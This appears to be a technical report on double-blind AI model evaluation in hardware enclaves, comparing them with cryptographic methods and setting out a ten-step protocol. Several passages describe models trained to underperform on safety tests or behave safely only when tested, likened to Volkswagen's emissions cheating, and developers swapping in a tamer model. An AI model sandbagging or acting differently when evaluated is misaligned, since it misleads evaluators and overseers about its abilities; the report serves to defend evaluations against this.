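# Confidential evaluation of AI models in secure enclaves when developer and evaluator do not trust each other

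## What a confidential model evaluation is and how an enclave makes one possible

A confidential model evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the developer, the company that owns the model, keeps it secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator keeps the test questions secret from the developer. The evaluator may be a government institute, a non-profit auditor or a competing company. If both secrets hold, the evaluation is double-blind. One way to run such a test is to load the model and the questions into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. In 2026 the auditing institute AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*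 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement of the test, describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

### Why ordinary testing exposes one side

ARC-AGI is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Its creators keep one set of questions fully private, but OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne recount in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). o3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, so a tester had to send every question through OpenAI's programming interface (API), where OpenAI could in principle keep a copy. The benchmark's creators accepted that risk for the semi-private questions but not for the private ones.

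They could have asked OpenAI for the model instead. A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Running it also requires the architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine, and the inference code, which turns an input into an output. Developers guard the weights because anyone with a copy of all three can run the model without limit, study it, or remove its safeguards. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving frontier weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators get direct access for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but most of these have close ties to the developer.

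OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for the Gemini pilot, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side took the risk in every earlier evaluation. That is about right for proprietary models, but not for open-weight models, which the evaluator can download without either side taking a risk.

Contracts help up to a point. A developer can promise to log nothing, and some sell a "zero data retention" option. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator has no evident way to verify such a promise, and even an honest developer can accidentally include test questions in a later training run.

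Such a slip causes benchmark contamination, in which the model has been trained on the test questions and its score partly reflects memory. Contamination is common. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that scores are inflated more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

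A developer might also use the questions deliberately to raise or lower its score in a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)*, a proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules, notes that a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tasks, so that it looks less capable than it is, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, then changed how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen could hardly have done this without knowing the test procedure in detail. Manipulating a test is easier for an AI developer, because it usually knows when the test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

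An evaluator may want to hide the grading method for the same reason it hides the questions. Suppose it scores a filter only by the share of harmful requests the filter catches. A developer who knows this can set the filter to flag nearly everything and get an excellent score, even though the filter would be useless in practice.

Some tests contain dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons or computer attacks, so a leak would do harm even if it didn't affect the scores. There is also a commercial reason to keep tests secret. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, observe that auditors could more easily operate as private businesses if their prompts remained their intellectual property.

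One argument against hiding the tests from the developer is that the developer could help improve the evaluation. After the group now known as METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote the remark, answer that a developer can provide most of that help by giving the evaluator more access to the model and more information about it, though the evaluator would still have to rediscover some of what the developer knows. They are more concerned that outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test, and suggest that an accreditation body might vet evaluators. An enclave does not address this second concern, because it can keep a test secret regardless of the test's quality.

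### What each side hides and what each side needs

The two parties want more than secrecy. Each also wants to be sure of certain things about the other's conduct.

| | Wants to hide | Wants assured |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, inference code, training methods and data, details of safeguards | The evaluator runs only the agreed tests and takes away only the agreed results |
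| Evaluator | Prompts, grading method, sensitive knowledge in either | The model is the right version, the agreed test ran on it, and nobody altered the result |

Bucknall and colleagues write $P_D$ for the information the developer wants to keep private and $R_E$ for the information the evaluator requires from the developer. If $P_D \cap R_E$ is not empty, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to withhold, and there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if $P_E \cap R_D$, the overlap between what the evaluator wants to keep private and what the developer requires, is not empty either. "Information" here includes assurances. In a plain question-and-answer test, the evaluator needs the answers and assurance that the right weights produced them, but it doesn't need to see the weights. The developer rarely needs the questions, which it sees as a by-product of checking that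 the evaluator stays within bounds. An enclave can give both sides these assurances without revealing the weights or the questions, which removes much of the overlap.

Some of the conflict between developer and evaluator remains even with an enclave. An evaluator who wants to read the model's internal activity is asking for what the developer most wants to hide. Evaluators measuring the upper limit of a dangerous ability often want a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer has its own reasons not to share.

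### The four roles

An enclave involves two roles besides the developer and the evaluator. The host physically possesses the machine. The chip vendor designs the processor, places secret keys in it and certifies them. On current servers, the vendor is usually Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the accelerator. The arrangement is easiest to reason about when a different organisation fills each of the four roles. In practice one organisation often fills more than one, and every such overlap changes who has to trust whom.

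*The developer is also the host.* The weights stay on the developer's premises, so the developer risks little. The evaluator sends its questions to a machine in the developer's building and relies on the enclave to keep out the developer, who has the most to gain from opening it.

When the evaluator is also the host, the developer carries the risk. In *NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme scheduled to begin testing in summer 2026, developers submit models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests them on data it keeps sequestered. The programme does not rely on enclaves for protection. NIST promises to handle both models and data as controlled unclassified information, so the developer's protection depends on people following the handling rules.

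*A cloud company is the host.* Neither the developer nor the evaluator has physical possession of the machine. If one of them rents it and starts the enclave, Trask and colleagues say the only extra power that party gains is the ability to switch it off. But the cloud company may have another role. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the host, and its services also signed and verified the enclave's report on the software it was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

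*The host is close to the chip vendor.* An enclave still requires trust that the host and the chip vendor won't collude to break the secrecy. A single company in both roles could break it alone. Even separate companies usually have ties. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* describes the confidential products of Microsoft's and Google's clouds as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators.

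Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), orders a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. An enclave would not resolve this objection, because it can prove that a test ran as agreed but not that the threshold was sensible.

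### How an enclave works

The two sides could hand everything to a neutral person who runs the test, reports only the score and deletes the rest. Bucknall and colleagues consider this possible but politically awkward, since the developer gives up control and the two sides have to find someone they both trust. An enclave is an attempt to have a machine do that person's job.

The CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. The GPU performs the same few operations on many numbers at once, and does most of the arithmetic when a large model runs. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the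 private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since it was signed.

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. The host controls the hypervisor and can therefore read any weights or test questions on the server. Four mechanisms prevent the host from doing so.

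**Isolation.** The processor blocks other software, including the hypervisor and the host's operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). With Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the enclave holds a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Large models need a GPU to run at a useful speed, and NVIDIA's H100 and later chips have a mode called GPU confidential computing that extends the protection to the GPU.

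Most of a computer's memory sits on chips separate from the processor, where someone with physical access could tap it. The processor therefore generates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software can read the key. The hypervisor still moves the data around, but only in encrypted form. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that the hypervisor can still track which parts of memory the enclave uses and when. These patterns can leak information.

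**Measurement.** As the enclave starts up, the system hashes each layer of software before running it, and the hardware records these hashes, called measurements. If the host substitutes a modified operating system or adds a program that copies the questions to disk, the measurements will be different.

**Attestation** lets a remote party check that a measurement came from a real enclave. During manufacture, the chip vendor places secret numbers in each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The vendor also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip uses its private key to sign the measurement together with a fresh random number supplied by the remote party. The random number prevents the host from passing off an old report as new. The remote party checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the reference value, which is the measurement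 it expects from the agreed software. It sends its secret only if the two match, over a channel that ends inside the enclave.

So far, the enclave protects one customer from one host. Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to show how it can also protect two customers from each other. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short, open program that takes two numbers, announces who owns the larger one, deletes everything and stops. One of them starts the program in an enclave. Both check the attestation, then send their numbers, and they learn only who is richer. In a model evaluation, weights and test questions take the place of the fortunes, and the program returns a score.

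Unlike the millionaires, who can read every line of their program, a developer may want to hide its inference code and an evaluator its grading code. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is trustworthy. If the agreed system includes a remote-login service, an administrator can log in and change things after the chip has signed its report. Gloria Z gives the example of a chatbot whose owner wrote it to send the owner's prompts to an outside company's API, so the data leaves the enclave even though the hardware works correctly. Each party therefore has to examine the software, or have someone it trusts do so, before it can rely on the measurement.

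The evaluation also depends on the chip vendor. Anyone who extracts a chip's secrets or gains use of the vendor's certification keys can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. No outside check would expose the forgery, so engineers call these keys part of the root of trust.

### Three settings

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the other side is able and willing to do.

In a *friendly audit* both parties want the evaluation to succeed, and the main danger is carelessness, such as forgetting to delete a log file or letting test prompts get into training data. Law and reputation discourage anything worse. Voluntary testing by a developer's own government is close to a friendly audit. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, under confidentiality and intellectual-property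 terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the government had not published the framework it finalised in August. For a friendly audit, an enclave on a commercial cloud is considerably better than a promise.

Rival companies have a motive to cheat and engineers skilled enough to do it, though they still answer to courts and customers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 entirely over a public API, so it had to send out its prompts, while Anthropic did not have to release its weights. Both companies accepted this for models already on the market. If the model were unreleased, or the evaluator planned to reuse the tests, each side would have reason to ask who has physical possession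 of the machine and whether that party's staff could tamper with it.

*Rival states* may have all of this, as well as unhurried physical access to the machine, intelligence services, and influence over a chip vendor on their own territory. Gloria Z thinks such an adversary could fairly easily extract keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory, and doubts that a state would agree to rely solely on vendors based in the other state's country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* lists enclaves as a way for inspectors to test a model that stays with its developer, and estimated in June 2025 that this was one to four years away. It also says that it is unclear how well current chips would resist a determined adversary, and that states might need new ones.

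## Choosing between enclaves, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation

Like enclaves, homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation can compute on two secrets at once. These cryptographic methods run on ordinary hardware, so nobody has to trust a chip vendor, but they are hundreds to many thousands of times slower. The slowdown hardly matters for a small classifier, but for a large language model it usually makes an enclave, or an arrangement with no special technology, such as a contract, the better choice.

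### How each method runs one layer of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these numbers through a stack of similar layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies nonlinear functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. The model runs the stack once to process the prompt, then about once more for each token of its answer.

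In an enclave, the processor decrypts the weights and the prompt inside protected memory, and the layer then runs as it would on any other machine.

*Under homomorphic encryption*, whoever runs the model calculates on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a system called Themis to do this for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. In a model evaluation, the evaluator would encrypt the prompt with its own key and send it to the developer. Anyone can add and multiply the encrypted numbers without the key, so the developer can keep its weights unencrypted on its own computers, multiply the encrypted prompt by them, and get the product in encrypted form.

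The scheme supports only addition and multiplication, so the developer must replace softmax and the other nonlinear functions with polynomials that approximate them over an expected range of inputs. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's limited capacity for further calculation. An operation called bootstrapping restores this capacity but is slow. In *Cachemir* (2026), a homomorphic system for text generation, bootstrapping takes 360 of the 478 seconds that one layer of Llama-3-8B needs per token on a CPU.

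The evaluator decrypts the output at the end. In most systems, it must then choose the next token, encrypt it and send it back, repeating this for every token of the answer. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that keeps this loop on the server so that the evaluator can go offline. The system takes 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights.

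*Under multiparty computation*, each secret number is split into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and each machine holds one. Suppose the prompt contains the number $x = 7$, the model contains the weight $w = 3$, and all sums wrap around at 100. The evaluator picks 58 at random, sends it to the developer's machine and keeps 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which wraps to 7. The developer splits its weight the same way.

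| | Developer's machine | Evaluator's machine | Sum, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt value $x$ | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| Weight $w$ | 91 | 12 | 3 |
| Random number $a$ | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Random number $b$ | 15 | 87 | 2 |
| Their product $c = ab$ | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Addition needs no communication. Each machine adds its own shares, giving 49 and 61, which sum to 110 and wrap to 10. Multiplication needs help from $a$, $b$ and $c$, which someone has prepared and split in advance so that neither machine knows them. The machines reveal two differences to each other, $d = x - a = 2$ and $e = w - b = 1$. The product they want is

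$$xw = (a+d)(b+e) = c + db + ea + de.$$

The developer's machine computes 70 + 2·15 + 1·60 + 2·1 = 162, which wraps to 62. The evaluator's machine leaves out the last term, $de$, and computes 40 + 2·87 + 1·45 = 259, which wraps to 59. The two results add up to 121, which wraps to 21, the right answer. Neither machine has learned the other side's secret, because a share of 58 is compatible with any value of $x$, and so is a difference of 2 to someone who doesn't know $a$. The machines must use fresh random numbers every time, because if they used the same $a$ for two prompt values, subtracting the published differences would reveal how far apart the values were.

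A model needs billions of such multiplications. Nonlinear functions are harder still because they involve comparisons, which take many rounds of messages. The fastest systems reduce the rounds with one-time keys that a "dealer" prepares beforehand.

### What each method asks the parties to trust

Homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of a mathematical problem and on each party keeping its own machines secure. Multiparty computation also relies on the parties that hold the shares not pooling them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a client that splits its prompt between two servers and must trust them not to collude. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator can each run one of the machines, and neither then has a reason to pool shares, because that would give away its own secret. The dealer remains a weak point. If the dealer in the example tells the developer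 that $a$ was 5, the developer can add the published difference of 2 to recover the prompt.

Most of these systems also assume that both parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from it. That assumption may fail in a safety test, because a developer that wanted a good result could run the encrypted questions through a safer model than the one under test, and the answers would still look plausible to the evaluator. Stricter versions of multiparty computation detect a party that departs from the protocol, with considerable overhead, but they don't verify which weights the developer supplied at the start. The parties therefore need a separate check of the model's identity whichever method they use. An enclave makes this check easier, because the agreed program can hash the weights before the test begins.

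If the developer can't read the questions, it can't see whether the evaluator is running the agreed test or trying to copy the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make abuse harder to monitor. Inside an enclave, the agreed program can limit the questions and release only a score. Cryptographic systems could do some of this too, but they would also have to run the grading under encryption.

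An enclave requires trust in the chip vendor, in the physical security of the machine and in the software inside. But it can hide the model's architecture, which the cryptographic systems usually treat as public.

### Speed, traffic and model size

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared a trusted third party, an enclave and multiparty computation on the same hardware. For the trusted third party, they loaded the model and the questions onto one cloud machine with an H100 GPU. For the enclave, they switched the GPU to confidential mode. For multiparty computation, they ran a system called Sigma on two machines, one for the model's owner and one for the test's owner, joined by a 24-gigabit-per-second connection. They averaged the running times over ten inputs.

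| Model and test size | Third party, seconds per question | Enclave, seconds per question | Multiparty computation, seconds per question | Multiparty traffic, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text classifier), 1,821 questions | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1.4 TB |
| VGG16 (image classifier), 10,000 images | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3.2 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi language model), 5,010 questions | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75.7 TB |
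| Llama-2-7B (language model), 5,153 questions | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 199 TB |

Llama-2-7B ran about 1% slower in the enclave. At these rates, the full test takes under five minutes in the enclave and 17.6 hours with multiparty computation. The researchers call the cryptographic overhead "tractable", which may be true for a test that runs once, but their two machines shared a very fast connection. Two organisations linked at one gigabit per second would need at least nine days to move 199 terabytes, even if the traffic split evenly between the two directions.

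Cryptographic systems have become faster since then, but the models they run haven't become much larger. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems published up to July 2026. The largest conventional model that any of them ran under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a size Sigma reached in 2024. One later system handles 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and another reaches 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. Purely homomorphic systems have reached at most 8 billion weights, according to *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 of them. The method in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) runs a 70-billion-weight model on private prompts,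 but it is for models whose weights are public.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs. This is close to the 20 seconds reported in the paper on Sylph, an earlier specialised system. On a single H100, TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same type of chip.

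Generating an answer takes longer. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per output token for Llama-2-7B on eight GPUs. Its method encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, which would suit a test with long public instructions and a short secret question. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimates 5.2 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one GPU.

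How long a test takes with each method depends mostly on the length of the answers. The table below shows calculated times for 1,000 questions with one-token answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and with 200-token answers. Das and colleagues collected the multiparty figures from the original papers.

| Method | Model and hardware | Measured cost | One-token answers | 200-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
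| Homomorphic (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs | 21.6 s per prompt | 6 hours | not measured |
| Homomorphic (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, eight GPUs | 85 s per prompt, 33 s per output token | 1 day | 77 days |
| Homomorphic (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, one GPU | 5.2 min per output token | not measured | 2 years |
| Multiparty with dealer (Sigma) | 13 billion weights, GPUs | 38 s and 19 GB per run | 11 hours | 88 days |
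| Multiparty with three servers (PUMA) | 7 billion weights | 164 s and 2.1 GB per output token | at least 2 days | 1 year |
| Mixed homomorphic and multiparty (BumbleBee) | 7 billion weights, CPUs | 832 s and 5.6 GB per output token | 10 days | 5 years |

The questions are independent, so a party with ten times the hardware could finish in about a tenth of the time. Sigma's figures leave out the dealer's one-time keys, which take up 419 gigabytes per run at this size. The keys would total 419 terabytes for the multiple-choice test and about 84 petabytes for the longer answers, if every token needs a full run.

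Many current tests need far more than 200 tokens per question. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would take almost four days per question at Park and colleagues' speed. For a larger model, with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project that generating one token would take about two minutes and 1.4 terabytes of keys with Sigma, or about four hours with a homomorphic system handling one question at a time. Without protection, the same model needs tens of milliseconds per token.

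All of these numbers are rough. Das and colleagues checked 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable, because the rest differed in what they protected, which parties had to be trusted or which overheads were counted. *Cachemir* reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, but Yu and colleagues measured 8.16 minutes when they rebuilt it in their own software on the same type of GPU. Anyone planning a cryptographic evaluation should first time a few questions on the machines they will use.

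The encrypted model may also differ from the model the evaluator wants to test. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The others retrained the model, replaced parts of it or left some of the prompt readable. Even a faithful implementation approximates the model's nonlinear functions. Yu and colleagues measured the effect through perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, and found that it rose by 1.6% on average for Llama-3-8B. An older system they tested raised it by 30%. A small average change is probably harmless for a multiple-choice test, but it is less reassuring for a safety test built on strange prompts. Fan and colleagues, for example, use ordinary text to choose the input range of their polynomial approximations, and say that this cannot guarantee that every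 input stays within it. An evaluator could run an open model with and without encryption on similar prompts to see whether the answers change.

Small models avoid most of these difficulties. Ma and colleagues run BERT-Base on a 128-token input in 1.15 seconds, so 1,000 inputs take about 19 minutes, plus 18 minutes to generate the keys. They treat the weights as public, and hiding them would take longer. The homomorphic version by You and colleagues takes 4.94 seconds per input on eight H100s, or 82 minutes for 1,000. Some of the filters developers use to catch harmful requests to chatbots are about this size. A developer and an evaluator who can't agree on a chip vendor can already use cryptography to test such a filter.

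### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a customer in a bar could prove that they are old enough to drink without showing the name, address and date of birth on their driving licence (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*).

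The developer first publishes a weight commitment, a hash that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The evaluator checks the proof without learning anything more about the weights. This would catch a developer who answered with a tamer model than the one it committed to, whereas ordinary homomorphic encryption does not.

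A zero-knowledge proof can keep the weights secret from the evaluator, but it cannot make an evaluation double-blind by itself, because the developer has to read the questions to run the model and construct the proof. It is useful when the questions are public or disposable and the dispute is over whether the developer ran the right model. Constructing the proof also takes much more computation than running the model, so an evaluator might ask for proofs on a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer has committed to all of them.

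### Third parties, on-site testing and contracts

Testing by a trusted third party is as fast as ordinary testing and can include any kind of test. However, it creates what Bluemke and colleagues call the "recursive oversight problem", in which the overseer ends up knowing more than anyone else and somebody then has to oversee the overseer. A third party that holds both the weights and the questions is also an attractive target for thieves. These risks are tolerable when a body already has the clearances and secure buildings, and both sides would trust what it reports.

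On-site testing needs no third party. The evaluator's staff bring the questions to the developer's building and run them on a machine with no network connection while both sides watch. Afterwards they wipe or destroy the drives. The weights stay on the premises, and the developer can see that nobody leaves with a copy. But the evaluator has to trust a machine that the developer supplied, and a visitor can't easily tell whether a large GPU server contains an extra drive or modified firmware. The evaluator could bring its own machine, but then the developer would have to trust that machine with its weights. On-site testing makes most sense for a single high-stakes test. It also works well with an enclave, because people who watch the machine throughout can prevent some of the physical attacks that an enclave resists poorly.

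A no-logging contract is the cheapest option and works with the largest models. It is worth having because testing without one has leaked a lot of test data. Rajore and colleagues cite a review of published research in which 42% of the papers may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through access that let OpenAI train on it, a total of 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. A contract makes such use a breach, but the evaluator can't easily detect it, and a court can't make a leaked question secret again. An evaluator can limit the damage by sending only questions it is willing to retire.

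### Hybrids and the final choice

Some designs combine an enclave with other protection, usually because no confidential GPU is available. *SpliTEE* (2026) keeps part of the model in a CPU enclave and sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected GPU, after adding random noise to obscure the prompt. It uses the GPU for speed, because running a model of about 3 billion weights entirely in the CPU enclave took 14 times as long as running it on the GPU. A developer should ask which weights the unprotected GPU receives. Das and colleagues report that attackers in 2026 recovered weights from systems that hid them by shuffling, and reconstructed prompts from the intermediate values of split models. Developers and evaluators who have a confidential GPU have little reason to accept these risks.

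A more promising hybrid for parties that do not trust each other would use multiparty computation and put only the dealer, which prepares the random numbers, in an enclave. The weights and the questions would never enter the enclave. An attacker who broke into it while it was preparing the random numbers could still recover both, but only if they also had a record of the messages between the two machines. The computation would still be as slow as any other multiparty computation.

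| Situation | Sensible choice | What the parties must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can retire the questions after one use | No-logging contract | The developer's promise and internal controls | The evaluator can't detect a breach |
| Both sides already trust the same institution | Third party | That institution's staff and security | One body holds both secrets |
| One important test, and staff can travel | On-site testing, preferably with an enclave | The supplied machine and the people watching it | Slow to arrange and hard to repeat |
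| Large model, long answers or repeated tests | Enclave with a confidential GPU | Chip vendor, host's physical security, agreed software | A hardware flaw can expose both secrets |
| Classifier or filter of roughly BERT's size | Multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption | Mathematics, honest conduct and any dealer | Heavy traffic or computation, and a public architecture |
| Model of up to about 13 billion weights, short answers, no acceptable chip vendor | Multiparty computation, or homomorphic encryption up to 8 billion | As for a small classifier | Hours to days per test, and approximated functions |
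| Public questions, but doubt about which model answered | Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics and the weight commitment | The developer sees the questions |
| No confidential GPU available | CPU enclave for a small model; a split design only if the weights are not secret | Chip vendor and, for a split design, the added noise | About 14 times slower, or weaker secrecy |

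## Designing the protocol between developer and evaluator

A developer and an evaluator who choose an enclave must still agree on what each sends to it, in what order, and what it may send back. Chip vendors designed enclaves for a simpler problem, in which a customer does not trust the cloud company. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) points out that an ordinary confidential virtual machine hides its contents from the host but is designed for users who trust each other.

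The two millionaires were safe from each other only because both could read their program. If one had kept part of it secret, that part could have hidden the other's bank balance in the last digits of a harmless-looking output. The enclave would have run the program faithfully, kept the cloud company out, and signed a correct report, but the first millionaire would still have learned the second's balance. Two users of the same enclave therefore need to agree on a program that protects both.

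### The ten steps

The sequence below combines procedures from Trask and colleagues, Thijsman and colleagues, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*.

1. *Agree the claim and the test.* Both sides sign a plan that names the model, the number of questions, the model's settings, the scoring rule, who receives which result, and how many restarts a crash allows. Without a plan, the evaluator can run several tests and report the most striking one, and the developer can dispute afterwards what the score meant.

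2. *Commit to weights and tests.* The developer sends a hash of its weights and inference code, and the evaluator sends a hash of its questions and grading code. Otherwise either side could swap its files later, for instance for a tamer model. The evaluator should add a long random number to its file before hashing it. A developer who suspects that the questions come from a known collection could otherwise hash that collection and look for a match.

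3. *Build the image*, the file from which the machine starts, containing the operating system, the drivers and the evaluation program. Each side compiles it from the same source code and checks that the hashes agree. If they skip this, they will later receive a measurement that they can't connect to any source code. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives an identical file every time. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to the enclave platform dstack, describes an easier method, which is to compile a fixed version of the source inside an enclave that attests to the build.

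4. *Launch.* One side starts the image on a rented machine, and the program creates a new key pair inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues require empty memory and no permanent storage at this point. On a reused machine, the next program might find questions left over from an earlier test.

5. *Attest.* Each side requests the enclave's signed report, which includes the new public key. A side that doesn't check the report may be talking to a modified program that saves everything. The two sides should also tell each other which public key they received. If they don't, the host can start two copies of the enclave, connect each side to a different one, and play the missing party in both.

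6. *Release keys.* Each side encrypts its files and sends the decryption key in a form that only the enclave can read. The program decrypts the files and compares their hashes with the commitments. If a side releases its key before attestation, the host may be able to read the files. In the design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, an authority separate from the machine's operator controls the release of keys.

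7. *Approve code.* Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run and signs its approval of that exact version. The program refuses to run anything that lacks either signature. Without this step, the evaluator could submit a "grading" program that outputs the weights.

8. *Run.* The program runs the approved code once. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes settings that limit a submitted function to named inputs and a single execution. An evaluator who could repeat the test at will could drop one question each time and learn from the change in score how the model had answered it.

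9. *Release the result.* The enclave signs a record that ties the result to the plan and the committed hashes, then sends it to the agreed recipients. If the record is unsigned, either side can alter the score or disown it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, advises developers to check logs and metrics for leaks as well.

10. *Destroy.* The program erases its keys and shuts the machine down. A machine left running still holds a working model and readable questions, which someone may extract later. Thijsman and colleagues keep all working files in memory, because the processor's encryption does not cover the disk.

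In this order, which follows Trask and colleagues, the secrets may already be inside the enclave when the two sides approve the code. This is safe only if the base program blocks unapproved code. More cautious parties can approve the code before releasing the keys.

Thijsman and colleagues also fix the plan before attestation. Their program accepts one plan, which they call a Commitment Manifest, and rejects any other until a full reset. It then signs the plan with a key that appears in the attestation report, so each side can check both the software and the plan before sending a secret.

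### When both sides bring secret code

An article in Lawfare argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because every party can examine it down to the byte. This advantage disappears when the inference and grading code are secret, because each side has to approve code it can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues start with mock interfaces. A mock is a fake model or test that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output as the real one. The developer's mock might take a prompt and return filler text, and the evaluator's might contain ten harmless questions. Each side writes and debugs its code against the other's mock. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer only needs to name it. Without mocks, bugs first appear in the real run, where an error message may contain part of a question and every fix needs new approvals. A useful mock also imitates awkward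 behaviour, such as refusals and answers cut off at the length limit.

Each side then submits its real code with the secret parts blacked out. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. For a model written with PyTorch, a public library for neural networks, the list would include functions that add and multiply arrays of numbers but none that open a network connection. The other side reads the visible code and the tool's result for the hidden parts, then approves or refuses.

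The argument for this method is that every program can be broken into smaller and smaller functions until each is too simple to contain a trade secret. If none of these functions can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either.

The claim about trade secrets is mostly right, because the secret is usually how elementary operations are combined, and the redaction hides that. But developers of the largest models also write their own operations to make their models run faster on their chips. In the Gemini pilot, Google found it too much work to replace its proprietary functions with public ones, and the evaluator accepted code that it could not fully inspect.

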